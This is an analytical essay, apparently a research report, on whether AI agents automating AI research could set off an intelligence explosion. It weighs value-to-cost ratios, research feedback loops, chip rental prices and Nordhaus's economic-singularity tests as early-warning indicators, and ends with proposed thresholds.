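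The dispute is about whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about leading models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and agents might find better ways to do so. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them.

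Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for work other than the final training of its products. This shows that experiments use a lot of computing, but not how much of it better ideas could save. If experiments made up 80% of a project's cost and researchers couldn't reduce that spending, even agents that cost nothing would cut the project's total cost by at most a fifth.

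The time each round takes is another limit. A model must exist before it can help design its successor, and training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the time per round approaches zero. If each round has a fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but only if each generation brings a larger improvement than the last.

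In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.2, the seventh doubling of efficiency takes three months and leaves the software 128 times as efficient as at the start. To keep accelerating with three-month training runs, developers would have to gain more than one doubling per run or improve the same model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch.

### What the research loop needs

A developer has a financial reason to hand AI research to agents when the full-cost ratio for that research, including the cost of experiments and checking, is above 1. METR's best agent achieved about 0.4 on a $10,000 run, although it was worth using on smaller budgets. A developer might accept a ratio below 1 to get ahead of competitors, because a better model can be worth far more than the researchers' pay.

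A high ratio means agents are much cheaper than humans today, but sustaining faster progress also depends on *r*, which measures whether each improvement makes the next one easier to achieve. If agents did research at a tenth of the human cost but *r* were 0.8, a developer would get a burst of progress that gradually faded.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test closer to what a developer can observe. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research output by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research output by at least 15%.

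They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since early 2025. They got this by taking the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey and spreading it over a 16-point increase in the index. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, which suggests the loop was well short of the threshold. But the researchers think the gain per point is rising, and an average over more than a year could hide a much larger recent gain.

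The gain per point can also be estimated from spending. In the same model, if a developer divides its research budget efficiently, the gain equals the share of the budget spent on running agents multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. For the gain to reach 15%, agents would therefore have to take up at least half of the research budget, or all of it if the factor is 0.15. The factor comes from older data, and no developer publishes the share it spends on agents. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level, so outsiders can't tell how close the share is to half.

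The two loops can also reinforce each other. On the researchers' scale, acceleration sustains itself when the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1. The 9% estimate gives the research loop a strength of a little under 0.6. If spending the revenue from better models on computing and data added just over 0.4, AI progress could accelerate even though neither loop was strong enough alone. Nobody has yet estimated this second contribution well, and it would act more slowly because data centers take years to build.

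### From AI progress to economic growth

Faster AI progress speeds up economic growth only if agents do a large share of the work people pay for. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, investment in chips and research increases available computing, which automates more tasks. Automation then raises output, part of which goes back into AI. Unlike the simple model with a constant *v*, GATE makes rapid expansion more expensive and lets users include energy limits and resources that people can't produce more of, such as land.

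GATE shows how these effects could interact, but it can't establish how fast the economy will grow. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, leaves out limits on data, and has a single planner choose all investment for the benefit of consumers. Real companies compete and often can't capture the full value of their research.

At the model's two extremes, workers whose tasks AI takes over either all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce. Moving them allows more growth because more people work on whatever is holding production back. Even so, if extra output from one task can't make up for a shortage of another, automating half of all work at no cost would at most double output.

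Automation also affects wages, which in turn affect the ratio. Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour and an agent can do the same work for $30, including the cost of checking it. If there is enough computing to run agents for everyone who wants them, employers won't pay a person much more than $30 for that work. If computing is scarce, buyers bid up its price until the agent costs nearly as much as the engineer.

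The ratio falls towards 1 whether wages fall or the price of computing rises, but different people gain. When wages fall, customers benefit and suppliers have less income to reinvest. When the price of computing rises, chip owners benefit and can afford to build more. In either case, people who do the parts of a job that agents can't do may earn more, because cheap agents make those parts relatively scarce.

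Economic growth thus requires a full-cost ratio above 1 across work that makes up much of the wage bill, and soon enough for companies to reorganise around it. AI research may speed up well before that. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and may not spread quickly to less orderly work. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

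## Whether the ratio gives early warning

A value-to-cost ratio can be accurate and still come too late to warn anyone. To count as a leading indicator, it should pass four tests:

- It moves before the outcome, counting from the day someone publishes the figure.
- It responds to the right cause, which is agents becoming more useful for what they cost. A change in wages, chip supply or the choice of tasks should not set it off.
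- It gives few false alarms.
- It is hard to game, so companies can't move it by changing what they reward or report.

### What the ratios showed before 2026

Economic growth has not sped up, so for now the ratio can only be compared with nearer-term outcomes, such as agents' abilities, AI companies' revenue and the automation of research. The table compares the ratios measured for models from 2024 and 2025 with what happened in 2026.

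| Category | Inference-only ratio | With checking or experiments | What followed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 17 near the time horizon | below 1 in METR's first trial, where AI slowed developers down | Longest time horizon rose from about 5 hours to a working week |
| Office work | 650 for GPT-4o, 185 for GPT-5 | 0.5 for GPT-4o, 1.6 for GPT-5 | Best win-or-tie rate rose from 48% to 74% |
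| Freelance projects | 1.7 on average | 0.6 on average | Best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% |
| AI research | no figure | above 1 on small budgets only | Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents did unaided rose from 23% to 46% |

The research entry comes from two tests that METR cites, RE-Bench (2024) and PaperBench (2025). In both, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

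Anthropic's revenue grew even faster than these measures, from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The ratio works best as an early warning for office work, where the full-cost ratio passed 1 between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o4-mini in April 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report on the market for rented AI chips, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later. The ratio passed 1 roughly a year before this surge, but OpenAI didn't publish the GDPval data until September 2025, so a forecaster would have had only about six months' notice.

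The surge also started in a different category, software. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The best field evidence on software in 2025 was METR's first trial, in which AI made experienced developers 19% slower. Anyone relying on that trial would have expected little growth in the use of coding agents, but it soon rose sharply.

The ratio gave no early warning in AI research, because METR published its NanoGPT results for 2025 and 2026 models together in July 2026. By then, agents were already doing a growing share of the leading developers' research.

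The record is too short to prove much. The same few models drove the results in all four categories, so the categories are not independent tests. Almost anything that rose during 2025 would also appear to have predicted 2026. Even if we count the office result as a correct call, one success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an indicator that is right only 5% of the time. We would need 14 independent correct calls in a row to show, at the same confidence level, that the ratio is right at least 80% of the time.

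### Why a crossing should come before adoption, and why it may not

The ratio could give early warning because firms act on cost. Wide and lasting adoption is unlikely while the full-cost ratio is below 1, unless suppliers sell at a loss. Once the ratio passes 1, firms have a reason to switch, but they need time to reorganise. A low ratio is therefore more informative than a high one, because rapid adoption of agents for a task is very unlikely at 0.5 but merely possible at 5.

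A high ratio also shows how far prices could rise before demand falls. SemiAnalysis claimed in early 2026 that AI tools return 5 to 10 times their cost, and concluded that chip rents could rise a long way before buyers cut back. SemiAnalysis uses these tools heavily and sells data on the chip market, and its claim did not come from a controlled measurement.

The case against using the ratio as an early warning is that the inference-only version passed 1 long before any large economic effect. For office work, GPT-4o's inference-only ratio was already about 650, while its full-cost ratio was only 0.5. Reliability, checking and reorganisation determined when agents became worth using, and the inference-only ratio leaves out most of these. Its growth is also a poor signal, because falling inference prices alone raise it 5- to 10-fold a year.

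A rising ratio doesn't guarantee rising spending. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI use surged in 2026 while growth in spending slowed sharply, because token prices fell. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the firms using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. If token prices halve and use rises by 60%, the inference-only ratio on existing work doubles but spending falls by 20%. Buyers benefit, but suppliers have less income to reinvest in computing.

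### The same ratio in translation and in AI research

Suppose the full-cost ratio reaches 20 in both translation and AI research, so that $1 million buys work that people used to charge $20 million for.

In translation, buyers save up to $19 million. Competition then lowers the price, and the ratio falls with it. If translators earned 0.1% of all wages, free translation would save the economy about 0.1% of its wage bill. People would also translate more, but none of this would make the next agent better.

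In AI research, the same $1 million might pay for a discovery that makes computing 2% more productive. For a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing, that gain is worth $200 million a year, and some of the freed capacity can run more research agents. A ratio of 20 in AI research could therefore be an early sign of faster progress, while in translation it would mainly mean that translation had become cheaper.

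Even in research, the ratio gives an incomplete warning because it mostly tracks efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing does on tasks that AI can already do. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and the share of tasks that AI can do both grow fast enough, and fast growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other. If agents learn new tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more work. Progress never kept accelerating in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

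### Rival indicators

The table judges the ratio and its main rivals by the same four tests.

| Indicator | Moves early | Right cause | Few false alarms | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-only ratio | Too early to be useful | Partly | No | No |
| Full-cost ratio | By months, in one case | Mostly | Too little data | Partly |
| Chip rental prices | No | Partly | No | Mostly |
| Computing investment | By years | Partly | No | Mostly |
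| Research tasks done unaided | Probably | Yes | Too little data | No |
| Measured productivity | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Nordhaus's tests | Mostly not | Partly | No | Yes |

**Chip rental prices** gave no early warning in 2025. They should rise when agents' work becomes more valuable, because buyers then compete for the chips that agents run on. But the market research firm TrendForce reported that rents fell from about $3.20 to $2.80 an hour that year. According to SemiAnalysis, the price of a one-year contract for an Nvidia H100 chip reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. That rise coincided with the surge in demand for agents.

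Rents also respond to supply. Memory prices rose four- to fivefold in the year to early 2026, server makers raised prices by more than their costs rose, and some operators delayed new capacity. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, links the extra supply partly to restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips, which are unrelated to what agents can do.

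The choice of price also matters. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions but had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that the median advertised price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45 in about two years, while that of the oldest fell from $1.77 to $1.06. For chips rented on demand, SemiAnalysis considers the share in use a better signal than the price, because providers seldom change their posted prices.

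**Computing investment** changes early because data centers take years to build, but it depends on what investors expect. A forecaster who treated the 2023 surge in chip sales as a warning would have been about three years early, and the later slowdown would have been falsely reassuring ahead of 2026. Figures for a single supplier are even noisier. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly because Broadcom switched to more powerful chips.

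**The share of research tasks that agents do unaided** comes closest to measuring the right cause, but it is also the easiest to distort, because developers choose the tasks, judge the results and decide whether to publish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes the lack of real-time indicators of rapid capability gains and proposes adding a standard version of this share to public trackers. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour. They argue that no single measure is enough, and that governments could collect the sensitive ones confidentially.

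Tracking AI capability directly gives less warning, because an acceleration becomes visible only after a developer has built the model (METR). The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models (Epoch AI). That acceleration came with a new kind of model, and a cost ratio for older models probably could not have predicted it.

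**Measured productivity** is the hardest measure to manipulate, since government statisticians calculate it from data on the whole economy. But it rises only after firms have changed how they work, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), which defines a singularity as the point where economic growth passes 20% a year. In the theory, whether this happens depends mostly on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour and other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Growth speeds up if the elasticity is above 1, because rapidly improving machines take over a growing share of production. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth.

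Nordhaus applied six tests to US data and concluded that the singularity was not near, and the version published in 2021 repeats that conclusion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the tests every month. The last column shows its results as of 1 July 2026.

| Test | Reason for it | Nordhaus's result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Machines can then keep growth going without more workers | Unclear, close to 1 | Left out, hard to estimate promptly |
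| Productivity growth is rising | This is the acceleration itself | Negative, about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Neutral, no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Income moves from workers to owners of machines | Positive, but about 2100 before it reaches 80% | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster and faster relative to output | Machines accumulate quickly | Negative, the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Left out, could move either way |
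| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Investment moves to computers and software | Positive, but more than a century away | Two measures mild, one strong |
| Official data miss productivity gains | Hidden gains should appear in industries that use the technology | Negative | Left out, no regular data |

The 80% figure comes from a simulation in which growth passes 20% a year at about the same time as capital's share of income passes 80%, so waiting for that level would give no warning. Treating any rise in the share as a warning would give one too early, because the share had already been rising for years when Nordhaus wrote.

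The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for 12 indicators in total. It compares each with values simulated from data up to 2019. A reading at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In July, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

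Six of the 12 indicators were mild or strong, compared with about 2.4 expected by chance if nothing had changed. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the indicators overlap and the method holds each one's baseline at its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. Both strong readings are such trends. Real interest rates are the most promising early signal of the 12, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and will demand higher returns. They were mildly elevated in July, though interest rates rise for many other reasons.

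### Readings that together would be a warning

No single indicator passes all four tests, but a few used together could offset each other's weaknesses. The thresholds below are judgments based on short data series and will probably need revision.

1. **Tasks that make up 10% of wages have a full-cost ratio above 2 at current prices.** Computer and mathematical jobs account for roughly 6% of US wages, so reaching 10% would require agents to pay off well beyond software. A ratio of 2 lets a firm spend as much on setup as on the work itself and still break even.
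2. **Buyers' spending on AI grows by more than 70% a year.** Spending on AI chips is growing at about that rate. If buyers' spending grows faster, income can pay for more of the expansion and investors' hopes for less. The measure has to be dollars, because token use can surge while spending stalls.
3. **Agents do half of all AI research work, by the hours it would take people.** While half the work still needs people, even free agents can at most double research output if nothing can replace the human part. The share should cover all research work, not only the tasks that researchers choose to hand over.
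4. **AI software becomes more than 3.7 times as efficient in a year.** This excludes savings from cheaper chips and lower profit margins, and assumes that research effort keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. It would put *r*, the measure of whether progress sustains itself, at about 1.5. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is too close to 1 to distinguish acceleration from a slowdown.
5. **The rent for a given chip holds steady for a year while chip sales at least double and server prices don't rise.** Newer chips offer 49% more performance per dollar each year, so an old chip's rent should otherwise fall by about a third. The condition on server prices rules out shortages like the one in early 2026.

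A warning of faster AI progress would require both the research share and software efficiency to pass their thresholds, since neither can make up for the other. A warning of faster economic growth would require both the wage share and buyers' spending to pass theirs. Steady chip rents would strengthen either warning by showing that demand was growing faster than supply, even as supply grew.

On public figures, neither research threshold has been reached. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, and Tadepalli's main estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's revenue is growing much faster than 70% a year, but Ramp's data suggest that business spending on AI is slowing. The economic warning can't be checked yet because nobody has measured the share of wages in tasks with a full-cost ratio above 2.
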